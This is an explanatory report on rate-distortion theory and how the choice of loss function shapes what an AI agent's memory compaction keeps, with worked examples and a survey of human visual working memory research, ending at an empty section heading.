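# Rate-distortion theory and the choice of loss function in lossy agent memory

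## Lossy compression and an agent's limited context

Rate-distortion theory is the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression, which means storing something in less space than a perfect copy would take and accepting errors in return. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, introduced rate-distortion theory in 1959. Its central question is how little information one can keep without exceeding a given amount of error. The theory underlies the compression of images, music and video (JPEG, MP3 and H.264), and psychologists have used it to study human memory. More recently, researchers have begun to apply it to the memory of AI agents.

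In this report, an AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. The model reads what it has so far, writes something or calls a tool, such as a web search or a command line, then reads the result and repeats. Its history is everything it has read, written and received from tools so far in a session. The history grows with every turn, but the model can only take in a fixed amount of text at once, so eventually some of the history must be discarded.

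### Why agents compact, and how

The fixed amount is the context window. *Context windows*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, defines the term as all the text a model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself. Standing instructions, user messages, tool results, descriptions of the available tools and the model's own reasoning all take up room. The unit is the token, a word or a piece of a word; sample code from Anthropic uses a rough rule of four characters to a token. As of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and the other recent Claude models have windows of a million tokens. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* estimates that 200,000 tokens come to about 500 pages, which would make a million tokens about 2,500 pages.

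Agents can fill a context window quickly. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied agents on jobs that last hours, such as rebuilding a program without seeing its source code, and reported an average output of several hundred thousand tokens per run. Many models' windows are smaller than that. Accuracy and recall also get worse as the token count grows, which developers call "context rot", so even a half-full window can hold too much. An agent with no plan for the limit stops when it gets there. Anthropic's servers, for example, reject a request whose input is larger than the window and cut off a response when the window runs out.

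The usual way around an agent's limited context is compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter version so that the agent can go on working. The most common form is self-summarization. The scaffold (the program that runs the model, carries out its tool calls and feeds the results back) counts tokens after each turn. When the count reaches a threshold, the scaffold adds a message asking the model to summarize its work so far. Once the model has written the summary, the scaffold discards the old context and starts a new one containing the standing instructions, the summary and a request to continue.

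Salle and colleagues put the typical threshold at 90 to 95% of the window. It can't be 100%, because the request for a summary has to fit in the window too. Inspect, the model-testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compacts at 90% by default, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*. Some developers compact much sooner. Anthropic's *Compaction*, which documents the January 2026 version of the company's summarizing service, gives a default of 150,000 tokens, or 15% of a million-token window. Space is hardly a problem at that point, so the reason for compacting must be that models work better with less in the window.

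In a worked example from Anthropic's *Context editing*, an agent reads through a directory of files to write a report. After more than fifty exchanges, its history approaches 100,000 tokens, and a summary of two or three thousand tokens replaces it. The summary leaves out the text of the files but keeps the number analyzed (52), the name of the file containing the findings (report.md), the test coverage (67%), the remaining work, and the user's preference for an executive summary at the top.

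The compactor is the model or procedure that produces the shorter version. It need not be the agent itself, and scaffolds often let developers use a cheaper model instead. The shorter version also need not be readable. OpenAI returns an encrypted item that carries the state of the work into the next window but isn't meant for people to interpret, so an outsider can't read it to check what was kept.

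A second approach deletes old content instead of summarizing it. Tool results are the obvious target, since a search or a long file can fill thousands of tokens and the agent often needs it only once. In the version that Salle and colleagues tested, the scaffold keeps the latest turn and the most recent 40,000 tokens of tool output. It replaces each older result with a short placeholder but keeps the tool's name and the arguments of the call. Anthropic's equivalent starts by default at 100,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent tool uses. This kind of deletion selects by age and type, without judging content, and leaves the remaining text unchanged. An agent can't tell from a summary what was left out, but when it finds a placeholder it knows that it once read a certain file and can recover the contents by reading it again, provided the file hasn't changed.

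Then there is saving the full history to a file. Salle and colleagues had the scaffold write everything to disk before each compaction and note the file's location in the summary. Inspect does something related as a matter of course: the program retains every message, and compaction changes only what the model sees. Nothing is lost from storage this way, but the agent still works from a summary, and it has to suspect that something is missing before it goes to look. In the experiments the saved file did not improve scores on any benchmark. On PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well with it as without, while GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to roughly 0.24. (Those are a few runs on three papers, with models that have since had successors, so the size of the drop shouldn't carry much weight.)

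Developers mix these methods. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes summarizing only the older turns and keeping the latest ones verbatim. Scaffolds commonly prune tool output first and summarize when pruning no longer frees enough room. A long run may also require many compactions. With the threshold at 160,000 tokens, Salle and colleagues counted an average of about 5 compactions per run for Claude Opus 4.6, 15 for GPT-5.4 and 28 for GPT-5.3-Codex. At 380,000 tokens, the averages were between 0.7 and 2.

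### Entropy, information and rate

To say what a good summary would be, one needs a way to measure how much a stored version retains, and a way to measure how bad its errors are. Information theory supplies the first. Its basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about something before one learns it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here X is a random variable, p(x) is the probability that it takes the value x, and the sum runs over all possible values. Entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a roll of a fair eight-sided die has 3, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of eight equally likely faces. Predictable outcomes have little entropy. If a software test passes 99 times in 100, its result has an entropy of only about 0.08 bits.

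Mutual information is the amount by which seeing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The last term is the average uncertainty about X that remains once one knows Y. Suppose someone rolls the eight-sided die and writes down only whether the result was odd or even. A reader of the note is left with four equally likely faces, or 2 bits of uncertainty. So the note carries 1 bit about the roll, however long the note is.

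Shannon developed these ideas for messages sent over a wire, but the mathematics also applies to information that is stored and recalled later. *An Ideal Observer Analysis of Visual Working Memory* (Sims, Jacobs and Knill, 2012) bases its account of human memory on this idea, treating memory as a channel whose input is what someone sees and whose output is what they later recall. A channel is a table that gives, for each original x, the probability that the memory returns each possible reconstruction x̂ (read "x-hat"). A perfect memory always returns x unchanged. The rate of the channel is the mutual information I(X;X̂), the average number of bits that the reconstruction carries about the original.

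### Distortion and the function R(D)

The other half is the distortion measure, or loss function, a rule d(x, x̂) that assigns a number to how bad it is to remember x as x̂. For quantities, a standard choice is the squared error, (x − x̂)². For answers that are either right or wrong, a standard choice is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for any mistake. The average distortion of a channel is the average of d(x, x̂) over all pairs, weighted by how often each pair occurs.

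Charalambous, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, give the standard definition that puts the two halves together:

R(D) = min I(X;X̂), over all channels p(x̂|x) whose average distortion is at most D

The definition is easier to read as a procedure. We are given the source, meaning the probabilities of the different originals, and the distortion measure. We choose an acceptable level of average distortion D, consider every possible channel, including absurd ones, and discard those whose average distortion is above D. The lowest rate among the remaining channels is R(D), the value of the rate-distortion function at D.

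Suppose an agent has to remember which of many tests passed, where half of them pass and each wrong memory has a loss of 1. It needs 1 bit per test for perfect recall, and no memory at all for an error rate of 50%, because it can guess. For an error rate D between these, the rate-distortion function is 1 minus the entropy of a coin that comes up heads with probability D. At an error rate of 11% that gives half a bit per test, so the agent can halve its memory and still remember 89% of the results correctly.

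The rate-distortion curve plots rate on the vertical axis against distortion on the horizontal. It starts high on the left, where the memory must be nearly perfect, and falls to zero at the distortion that results from guessing with no memory at all. The curve never rises, and it bows toward the corner where both rate and distortion are zero. It has this shape because a memory can use an accurate, high-rate scheme half the time and a less accurate, low-rate scheme the other half, which puts it midway between the two on both axes. The best scheme can't do worse than that midpoint. No memory, silicon or biological, can be below the curve, and a memory above it could make smaller errors with the same number of bits.

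The case with the cleanest formula is a quantity that follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with variance σ², under squared error:

R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D) for D up to σ², and zero beyond

Suppose an agent times a build that takes an hour on average, with a standard deviation of 4 minutes and so a variance of 16. If the agent stores 0 bits about a particular build, its best guess is one hour, and the average squared error is 16. One bit reduces that error to 4, because ½ log₂(16/4) = 1. Two bits reduce it to 1, and three bits to 0.25. Each bit divides the squared error by four and so halves the typical error, from 4 minutes to 2, then 1, then 30 seconds. The first bit removes 12 units of squared error, while the third removes only 0.75. Reducing the error to zero would take infinitely many bits, because an exact real number has infinitely many decimal places.

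One can read the curve in either direction. An engineer who knows what quality the customer will accept can look up the rate it requires. An agent's budget is fixed, so the curve instead gives the smallest distortion that the budget allows.

### From bits to summaries

Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, apply the theory to compaction in that second form. The history H is the original, and the compactor C turns it into a compact version Z that must fit a budget B. The agent later receives a query Q, the question or situation for which it needs its memory, and answers from Z and Q. A loss ℓ compares its answer with the right answer Y. The best compactor minimizes the average of ℓ while keeping Z within B. The probability table still applies fairly well, because language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so one history can lead to many different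 summaries, each with its own probability. The reconstruction has no counterpart here, since the agent never tries to rebuild its history from the summary, and this version of the theory penalizes only wrong answers.

The fit is looser for the budget. Colaco and Lahjouji measure rate in a unit that suits the kind of memory: bytes for a model's internal cache, tokens for a prompt, size of the store for an agent's notes. But R(D) is measured in bits. Models commonly choose each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 to 150,000 entries, so one token can carry at most about 17 bits (the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size). A 2,500-token summary can therefore carry at most about 42,500 bits. Actual prose carries far fewer, because a reader can guess much of each sentence from what comes before. And only bits *about the history* count toward the rate. A heading like "Next steps" that appears in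 every summary carries none, while a file path of the same length may carry dozens. So a token limit caps the rate without determining it, and two summaries of equal length can differ a great deal in how much they retain.

Shannon's theorem guarantees that any rate above R(D) is enough to get as close to distortion D as one likes, but only for a coder that handles long blocks of independent draws from the same source. The guarantee can fail for a single draw. In the build-time example, one bit was supposed to bring the squared error down to 4. With just one build to remember, the best use of one bit is to record whether it took more or less than an hour and then guess about 3.2 minutes to that side, which leaves an error of 5.8. To do better, the coder has to encode many builds together. For a hundred builds, it could use a hundred bits to choose the best match from a huge prepared set of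 hundred-item lists. The error per build gets closer to 4 as the lists get longer.

An agent compacts one history at a time. A history of 100,000 tokens can be treated as a long block for some of its contents, such as hundreds of similar test results. But the events in a history depend on one another, and the mix changes as the work moves from reading to writing to debugging. Some items also occur only once, such as an instruction the user gave in the second message and never repeated, so there are no similar items over which errors could average out. Because distortion in the theory is an average over cases, a compactor with an excellent average can still ruin an individual session.

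The impossibility half of the theorem applies better to agent memory. No compactor can average fewer than R(D) bits per history while keeping average distortion at or below D, whether it handles one history or a million. A second summary written from the first can't contain more information about the original history than the first did, unless the agent goes back to its files. The theory therefore sets a minimum rate for each level of distortion, but nobody can calculate R(D) for a real session because nobody knows the probabilities of all the histories an agent might have. Researchers report token counts and task scores instead.

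Rate-distortion theory takes the distortion measure as given, but a compactor has only a prompt to work from. Anthropic's default prompt for the January 2026 version instructs the model to write down "anything that would be helpful" for continuing the task. The prompt that Salle and colleagues used lists the work done, the files being modified, the next steps, technical decisions, and constraints that should persist, though the summaries often left those constraints out. Neither prompt specifies how serious each omission would be, or whether forgetting a prohibition is worse than forgetting a file name. The compactor has to make such trade-offs in nearly every line, because it has only a few thousand tokens to summarize a history of a hundred thousand. Weighting the omissions differently would produce a different summary within the same token budget.

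## How the distortion measure decides what is kept

How much one omission matters relative to another has to be decided outside rate-distortion theory. In *Rate Distortion Theory*, a chapter of their information theory textbook, Cover and Thomas (1991) take the source probabilities and a distortion measure as given and calculate everything else from them. The calculation works equally well with a bad measure. For example, shifting a speech recording very slightly in time makes no audible difference but produces a large squared error between the two waveforms, so a compressor built to minimize squared error would use bits to preserve timing differences that nobody can hear.

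Claude Shannon had already seen this in 1948, when he sketched the theory he would fully work out eleven years later. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, he listed squared error, absolute error and a frequency-weighted error as possible measures. For speech and music, he wrote that the measure depends on the "structure of the ear and brain". One possible measure for speech is the share of words that listeners misunderstand. Shannon thought that enough experiments could in principle reveal the listener's measure, and psychologists have since applied this idea to memory.

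Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) write in *The information bottleneck method* that the choice of distortion function "is not part of the theory", and that an arbitrary choice amounts to an arbitrary selection of features. They propose naming a second variable, Y, that the compressed version should help to predict. The distortion measure then follows mathematically as the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the predictions of Y made from the original and those made from the compressed version.

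This removes the need for a table of penalties, but someone still has to choose Y. For a speech recording, Y might be the words or the speaker's identity, and a good compression for one could be useless for the other. For an agent, Y might be its next command or the user's judgment of the finished job. The derived measure also weights mistakes by how much predictive information they lose, so failing to predict a harmless command can count as much as failing to predict a deletion.

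### The optimal channel

Once we have a measure, we can work out the best memory exactly. The budget sets a limit on the rate R, and we want the channel with the smallest average distortion D within that limit. The usual trick is to turn the limit into a price. Jakob and Gershman (2023), in *Rate-distortion theory of neural coding and its implications for working memory*, write the problem as:

minimize R + βD

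The number β (beta) is the extra rate required, at the optimum, to reduce the average distortion by one unit. It equals the steepness of the rate-distortion curve at the point where the memory operates. β is small when the storage budget is tight, because the curve is flat there, and it grows as a larger budget moves the memory to the steep part of the curve.

Let Q(x̂|x) be the channel, and let Q̄(x̂) be the overall frequency with which the memory returns x̂, averaged over all originals. Written out in full, the quantity to minimize is

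R + βD = Σ p(x) Q(x̂|x) [ ln( Q(x̂|x) / Q̄(x̂) ) + β d(x, x̂) ]

with the sum running over every pair of x and x̂. (Natural logarithms keep the algebra tidy. They give R in nats, and a nat is about 1.44 bits.)

Now fix one original x and move a sliver of probability from one reconstruction to another. If the channel is already optimal, no such move can lower the total, so every reconstruction in use must have the same marginal cost. That marginal cost, after dividing by p(x), is just the expression in square brackets. The derivative also produces a +1 from the logarithm and a −1 from the effect on Q̄, and these cancel. So the bracket must equal some constant that depends only on x. Calling the constant −ln Z(x) and rearranging gives the optimal channel:

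Q*(x̂|x) = Q̄(x̂) exp(−β d(x, x̂)) / Z(x)

The distortion measure appears only in the exponential. Each extra unit of distortion multiplies the probability of a reconstruction by exp(−β), so errors quickly become rarer as their distortion increases, while small ones remain fairly common. The factor Q̄(x̂) gives more weight to reconstructions that the memory produces often, because they carry little information and so use little of the rate budget. Z(x) only makes the probabilities for each x add up to 1. At β = 0, the reconstruction does not depend on the original. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the available reconstruction with the least distortion.

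Multiplying every distortion by ten while keeping the budget fixed divides β by ten and leaves the optimal channel unchanged. Adding a term that depends only on x, such as the harm from a disk failure that happens whatever the agent remembers, also leaves the channel unchanged, because the term cancels between the exponential and Z(x). Cover and Thomas set this result as an exercise. With a fixed budget, then, only comparisons between errors matter. If storage had no fixed limit but counted toward the total being minimized, higher stakes would justify a bigger memory. *A resource-rational theory of set size effects in human visual working memory* (van den Berg and Ma, 2018) models the brain this way, as minimizing a weighted sum of the loss from errors and the neural cost of storage. In this model it is sometimes best to store only some of the relevant items, or none.

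A small example shows how strong the effect of the exponential is. Suppose an agent has to remember whether a backup finished, which happens in half of all sessions, and can use only a quarter of a bit to do so. If both possible mistakes have a loss of 1, the best memory is wrong 21% of the time in either direction. Now suppose that remembering a backup that never happened has a loss of 10, because the agent will delete files that it can't restore, while forgetting a real backup still has a loss of 1, because the agent only has to run it again. With the same quarter of a bit, the best memory reports a nonexistent backup about once in 80,000 times and misses a real one 58% of the time. It makes more mistakes than the first memory, but its average loss is 0.29, against 1.18 for the first memory under the same loss function.

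The formula is circular, since Q* depends on Q̄, which is an average of Q*. Shannon, who had derived an equivalent exponential form in 1948, said such solutions "seem to be of little value" because they were hard to evaluate. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, published in 1972, handles the circularity by iteration. It starts with all reconstructions equally common, computes the channel from the formula, recomputes Q̄ from the channel, and repeats until neither changes. *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (Krishnamachari, 2026) reports that this typically takes 20 to 50 rounds for a yes-or-no source. Other sources often require iteration because the optimal channel often has no closed form, as *Computability of the Optimizer for Rate Distortion Functions* (2025) points out.

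### Four facts and two bits

Suppose an agent's history settles four yes-or-no questions:

- Did the nightly job finish? The answer is in a log entry of 400 tokens.
- Is the project on the new version of a library? (60 tokens)
- Is the failing test in the server code? (30 tokens)
- Must the agent get the user's approval before deleting anything? (10 tokens)

Both answers to each question were equally likely beforehand, and no answer gives a clue to another. So each fact contains one bit of information, however much text it takes up in the history. The budget is two bits. For now, we assume that the compactor either keeps a fact or drops it, and that the agent guesses any dropped fact and is wrong half the time. The average distortion from dropping a fact is then half the distortion from remembering it wrongly.

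The distortion measure could be fidelity to the text, with each fact weighted by its length in tokens. With this measure, the compactor keeps the log entry and the library version and drops the test and the rule.

Distortion can also be measured by the points lost on the task. Suppose the agent will need the location of the failing test with probability 0.9 and will lose 10 points if it remembers it wrong. It will need the library version with probability 0.5 and will lose 6 points if it remembers that wrong. The log entry, which was the most valuable item under the previous measure, has no effect on the score. Neither does the rule, because grading only involves running the finished program, and deleting a folder doesn't affect the grade. A wrong memory of the test location loses 9 points on average and a wrong memory of the version loses 3, so those are the two facts to keep.

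But the user does care about the folder. Suppose the agent faces a choice about deleting something in 5% of sessions, and breaking the rule would mean a loss of 1,000 points for the user. The average loss from misremembering the rule is then 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 points, more than for the other facts combined. The compactor keeps the rule and the test and drops the version.

In the final case, the penalty is still 1,000, but an occasion to delete arises in only 0.2% of sessions. The table gives the expected loss from dropping each fact under each of the four measures.

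| Fact | Length in tokens | Task score | Task score and rule | Rule seldom needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log entry | 200 (kept) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Library version | 30 (kept) | 1.5 (kept) | 1.5 | 1.5 (kept) |
| Failing test | 15 | 4.5 (kept) | 4.5 (kept) | 4.5 (kept) |
| Approval rule | 5 | 0 | 25 (kept) | 1.0 |

In the last column, the expected loss from dropping the rule is ½ × 0.002 × 1,000 = 1.0. That is less than the 1.5 from dropping the library version, so the compactor drops the rule, which is the right choice by the measure it was given. Breaking the rule would still be as bad for the user as before. The agent now breaks it in about one session in a thousand, and in exchange avoids a 6-point mistake about the library in one session out of four.

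### Probability times cost

The optimal memory dropped the rule because the calculation uses only the product of a fact's probability of use and the loss from getting it wrong. A fact needed in every session with a loss of 2 therefore has the same weight as one needed in 0.2% of sessions with a loss of 1,000. Jakob and Gershman use the same product in their model of human memory, where they multiply the loss from misremembering each item by the probability that the experimenter will ask about it.

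The product follows from defining distortion as an average. Shannon argued that if a long enough sample is typical of the source as a whole, any reasonable evaluation of a communication system can be written as an average over pairs of original and reconstruction. A telephone line meets that condition well enough, but a user who hands an agent one important job doesn't get a long sample, and may reasonably care more about the worst outcome than about the average. Cover and Thomas note that one might instead judge a sequence by its largest single error, but that their results don't apply directly to that case. *Rate-distortion Theory with Non-finite Distortion Measures* (2014) extends the theory to measures that forbid certain reconstructions by giving them infinite distortion, which is one way to express a limit that may not be traded away.

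When losses are finite, the choice can depend on numbers that nobody knows well. In the example, the rule and the library version are equally worth keeping when the rule's probability of use is 0.003. A developer who looked through 500 past sessions would expect to find one occasion for deleting if the true probability were 0.002 and one or two if it were 0.003, too small a difference to tell them apart. The compactor usually has even less evidence. Colaco and Lahjouji describe the signals that compaction methods use, such as the attention a model pays to a passage or its own judgment of salience, as stand-ins that take little compute for a distortion that can't be computed when the choice has to be made.

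The expected loss also depends on what the agent does when it doesn't know. In the example, it guessed, and a wrong guess in either direction produced the same loss. But asking for unnecessary approval is only a small nuisance. If the agent asked before deleting whenever it was unsure, forgetting the rule would add very little loss, and the compactor could use the space for the library version.

It is less clear whether people trade probability against cost in this way. *No effect of monetary reward in a visual working memory task* cites several experiments in which people remembered an item more precisely when it was more likely to be tested, and one in which they did better on items with a higher reward. Its own experiment found no effect of monetary reward.

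### Partial fidelity

Keeping some facts whole and dropping the rest isn't actually the best use of two bits. For a yes-or-no fact with equally likely answers, Q̄ is ½ for both answers, and the optimal-channel formula reduces to

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(βw))

where w is the fact's weight, its probability of use times its cost. With w = 1 this is the relation that Krishnamachari derives for a yes-or-no source, solved for the error rate. A fact with no weight gets an error rate of one half, which is pure guessing. Any fact with positive weight gets at least a little fidelity.

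The rates of independent facts add up, as *Stochastic Chase Decoding for BMS Channels via Rate Distortion Theory* (2026) sets out for yes-or-no sources. All four facts therefore share one value of β, set so that their rates total two bits. When the rule has a weight of 50, β is about 0.38. The rule gets nearly a whole bit and is almost never wrong. The test gets 0.8 bits and has a 3% error rate. The version gets 0.2 bits and has a 24% error rate, and the log entry gets nothing. The expected loss is 1.0, compared with 1.5 for keeping the rule and the test whole.

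When the weight of the rule falls to 2, β rises to about 0.85. The test now takes almost a full bit, the version 0.63 bits and the rule 0.38. The agent misremembers the rule 15% of the time, far more often than before. If it dropped the rule entirely, it would get the rule wrong 50% of the time, and the expected loss would be 1.0 instead of 0.53.

A fact's storage grows more slowly than its weight. In the first of these cases, the rule weighs more than five times as much as the test but gets only a quarter more storage, because each extra bit about the same fact reduces distortion less than the one before. People show a similar pattern. In *Strategic allocation of working memory resource*, Yoo, Klyszejko and colleagues (2018) asked participants to remember the locations of four targets that had different probabilities of being tested. Participants gave more memory to the likelier targets,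 but less than a proportional share, and gave the unlikely targets more than a proportional share. A model that minimizes expected error fitted these results well.

An important fact can still get no storage if its answer is predictable enough. Once a blind guess is wrong less often than the error rate in the formula, storing bits about the fact gains nothing. The same happens with normally distributed quantities under squared error. In the optimal scheme that Cover and Thomas derive, every quantity that gets bits has the same remaining error, and any quantity whose variance is below that error gets none.

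As with the build times, these fractions of a bit are attainable only by encoding many facts together. Krishnamachari works through the smallest case, in which one bit must store two equally important yes-or-no facts. Keeping one and guessing the other gives an average error rate of 25%, and no one-bit code for a single pair can do better. Encoding many pairs in long blocks could bring the error rate close to 11%. But a session usually contains only one rule about deleting files, so in practice the summary either mentions it or doesn't, which is close to the options in the table.

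## Human perception and working memory as codes of limited capacity

People also take in far more than they can keep. Within a few years of Shannon's first paper on information theory, researchers began to describe the senses as codes. In 1954 the psychologist Fred Attneave argued that much of what reaches the eye is redundant, because viewers can usually guess one part of a scene from the part next to it, and that perception strips out some of this redundancy. In 1961 the neuroscientist Horace Barlow similarly proposed that sensory neurons recode incoming signals to reduce redundancy while losing little information. Researchers call this the efficient-coding hypothesis.

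Zipping a file removes redundancy, so the file gets smaller but still unpacks into an exact copy. Once the redundancy is gone, shrinking the file further means discarding information, and the original efficient coding hypothesis doesn't specify what to discard. Marzen and DeDeo (2017), in *The evolution of lossy compression*, point out that researchers knew much less about discarding information than about coding it efficiently. In their example, an animal can treat lions and tigers as one category but must not mistake a tiger for a bush. Later versions of efficient coding therefore assign a loss to each error and look for the code with the lowest average loss within a limited capacity, which is the rate-distortion problem. The MP3 format uses both ideas, as Bates, Lerch and colleagues explain in *Adaptive allocation of human visual working memory capacity* (2019). It takes advantage of some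 frequencies being more common than others, and it is less exact about the ones that the ear can barely tell apart.

### Arrows, lines and leaves

Most of the human evidence concerns visual working memory, which stores what a person has just seen and keeps it for a few seconds. Sims and colleagues modeled this memory as a channel in 2012. They derived a new prediction from the Gaussian formula, in which each additional bit halves the typical error. Suppose an observer has two bits for the direction of an arrow. If the arrows mostly point close to straight up, with a standard deviation of 15 degrees, the typical error is just under 4 degrees. If the standard deviation is 60 degrees, the typical error is 15 degrees. So people should remember the same arrow less precisely when it comes from a more varied set.

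Fourteen people took part in the arrow experiment. On each trial they saw one, two, four or eight colored arrows for half a second, then a blank screen for half a second, then one of the arrows again, turned by 2.5 to 40 degrees. They had to say which way it had turned. The standard deviation of the directions was 15 degrees in two of the four sessions and 60 degrees in the other two. Another fourteen people did the same task with line lengths, whose spread also differed by a factor of four. Each person completed 3,584 trials, with an eye tracker checking that they kept looking at the center of the screen.

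People did worse with the more varied sets in both experiments. Even with one arrow to remember, their accuracy was 3.5 percentage points lower, and with two it was 7.4 points lower. Because varied sets contain more extreme items, and long lines could be harder to compare, Sims and colleagues also looked only at trials from the high-variance sessions in which the tested items had the same distribution as in the low-variance sessions. People still did worse on these. Their memories also leaned toward the average, as they should if the brain fills in a vague memory with what is typical. After an unusually long line, people tended to report that the test line had grown, and this bias was stronger when they had more lines to remember.

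Bates and colleagues found the same effect of variety with 324 people recruited online, who compared pictures of artificial plants from memory. For three groups, the leaf widths followed bell curves with different averages, while a fourth group saw all widths equally often. All four groups started about equal, but the bell-curve groups did better than the fourth as they learned which widths to expect. They scored 84%, 81% and 78%, while the fourth group scored 75%, 71% and 73% on plants with matching widths.

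Both analyses assumed squared error. Sims and colleagues chose it because it approximates how people seem to weigh movement errors. The results are good evidence that memory adapts to what is common, but they don't test which errors people treat as serious.

### Slots and shared resources

The arrow and line experiments also bore on a long dispute about the limits of working memory. According to slot models, people have three or four slots, each of which holds one object at a fixed precision, and any further objects are lost. According to resource models, a single pool is divided among all the objects in view, so each additional object makes memory of the others less precise. Neither kind of model had a unit for measuring the precision of a slot or the size of the pool.

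Sims and colleagues fitted both kinds of model in their existing form and in a version that measures capacity in bits. The versions in bits fitted much better, largely because the existing ones could not explain well why the variance of the items matters. The results favored neither kind of model over the other. With arrows, precision kept falling between four items and eight, where a slot model predicts that it levels off. Yet in the high-variance sessions people also seemed to guess more often when there were eight arrows, as if they hadn't stored some of them at all.

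The best model let the number of stored items vary from trial to trial, with no upper limit, and divided a fixed capacity evenly among them. People stored many items vaguely on some trials and a few items precisely on others. The estimated capacity was about 4.5 bits for the whole display in both experiments, enough to distinguish about 23 equally likely alternatives. It did not clearly change with the number of items or their variance.

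Storing everything on every trial would have been the best policy for these tasks, but only slightly. In simulations with the same capacity, accuracy on the arrow trials was 81.1% with this policy and 80.6% with a four-slot memory. Because the gain was so small, the experiments can't show whether people would find the best division of their memory if it made a larger difference.

### Confusion and the cost of error

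A bird that has eaten one poisonous butterfly should avoid others that look like it. In 1987 the cognitive scientist Roger Shepard proposed a "universal law" of such generalization, under which the tendency to treat one thing as another falls exponentially with the distance between them in a "psychological space", where similar things are close together. The law has held up well across several senses and species. Shepard explained it as the result of inference, since the bird has to guess how far the category of poisonous butterflies extends.

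Rate-distortion theory leads to the same law by another route, as Sims showed in *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception* (2018). Shepard measured generalization between two stimuli x and x̂ as

G = √[ p(x̂|x) p(x|x̂) / ( p(x|x) p(x̂|x̂) ) ]

The top line contains the two possible confusions and the bottom line the two correct answers. Now substitute the optimal channel, Q̄(x̂) exp(−β d(x, x̂)) / Z(x), for each probability. Every Q̄ and every Z appears once above the line and once below, so they all cancel. If the loss is the same in both directions and zero for a correct answer, what remains is

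G = exp(−β d(x, x̂))

The probability of confusing two stimuli therefore falls exponentially with the loss assigned to that confusion. Shepard's law is the special case in which the loss equals the psychological distance between the stimuli.

Sims applied the formula to nine published experiments in which people had to identify stimuli such as tastes, colors, textures and sounds, and the data lay almost exactly on exponential curves. This fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sims estimated the loss function from the same confusions that the curves were supposed to explain. If the loss for every pair of stimuli is a free parameter, one can place almost any data on an exponential curve.

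Three further tests are harder to pass. One uses data from a 1955 experiment in which listeners identified consonants through six levels of background noise. Because β is also the steepness of the rate-distortion curve, a change in the information rate should change the slope of the exponential by a predictable amount. Sims predicted the slopes closely without adjusting any parameter to fit them.

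The second test relied on the fact that a loss, unlike a distance, can differ by direction. In a 1978 experiment, people identified the loudness of tones for points that they could exchange for money. The loss function that Sims inferred was asymmetric when overestimates lost more points than underestimates, and symmetric when the penalties were equal. The last test used the JPEG compression algorithm instead of people or animals. Sims compressed photographs and counted how often JPEG replaced one pixel value with another. The frequency of these confusions also fell exponentially with the error, measured on the scale that JPEG uses. Shepard's explanation can't account for this result, because JPEG doesn't infer where a category ends.

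### A neural gain for β

An optimal channel is a table of probabilities, and Jakob and colleagues showed how a population of neurons could produce them. In their model, the neurons store colors from a color wheel, and the loss is the negative cosine of the angle between the true color and the remembered one, times a constant. This loss behaves like squared error for small errors but flattens out toward the opposite side of the wheel, where a slightly larger error adds almost nothing.

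Each neuron has a preferred color φ. When the color θ has been shown, the neuron fires at a rate proportional to

exp(−β d(θ, φ) + w)

and each spike counts as a reading of that neuron's preferred color. The term w is the neuron's excitability. It goes up when the neuron fires and drifts down when it doesn't, so over time it comes to reflect how often the memory has returned that color. In effect w stands in for the logarithm of Q̄, which makes the expression the optimal channel again. β becomes the neural gain, or how strongly the neurons respond to what was shown. When the circuit carries less information than its capacity allows, the gain goes up, and when it carries more, the gain comes down.

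This reproduces several well-known effects. With more items to remember, the gain falls and every memory becomes less precise. When a cue marks one item as three times as likely to be tested, that item gets more of the capacity.

Timing matters because capacity in this model is an average over time, so a pause between trials leaves more for the next one:

rate while remembering = capacity × (retention time + pause) / retention time

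In one experiment that Jakob and colleagues reanalyzed, people held six colors in mind for 1 or 3 seconds, with pauses of 1 or 7.5 seconds between trials. By the formula, a 1-second wait with a 1-second pause allows twice the average rate, while a 3-second wait with a 7.5-second pause allows 3.5 times the average rate. Memory should therefore be better after the longer wait, and the original experimenters had found that this can happen.

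A recently seen color pulls the next answer toward it because a neuron's excitability outlasts the trial. In human data, this pull is stronger after a longer wait before answering and weaker after a longer pause between trials, and it builds up over a session. The model reproduces all three effects. It also predicts a stronger pull when people have more items to remember, which nobody had checked as far as Jakob and colleagues knew. In existing data from 90 people, they found a stronger pull with three colors than with one.

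The way Jakob and colleagues fitted the model makes these matches more convincing. They estimated three parameters from seven people in a single experiment, then applied the averages unchanged to the other datasets, except in the timing experiment, where people's answers were unusually noisy and they set the capacity separately. They also compared the full model with two simpler versions, one with a fixed gain and one with fixed excitability, and with an earlier neural model. The data from the experiment used for fitting didn't distinguish the four models. In each of the seven other experiments, the full model was the most likely to be the most common among the participants, with probabilities from 0.66 to nearly 1.

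The evidence from neural recordings is weaker. Jakob and colleagues reanalyzed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember a location. Errors were smaller in sessions with a higher estimated gain, but the correlation was only −0.32, so gain accounted for about a tenth of the variation. The monkeys also did better after a bad trial than after a good one. The model predicts this, since a circuit raises its gain after running below capacity, but monkeys that simply tried harder after a mistake would show the same pattern.

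### What people choose to store

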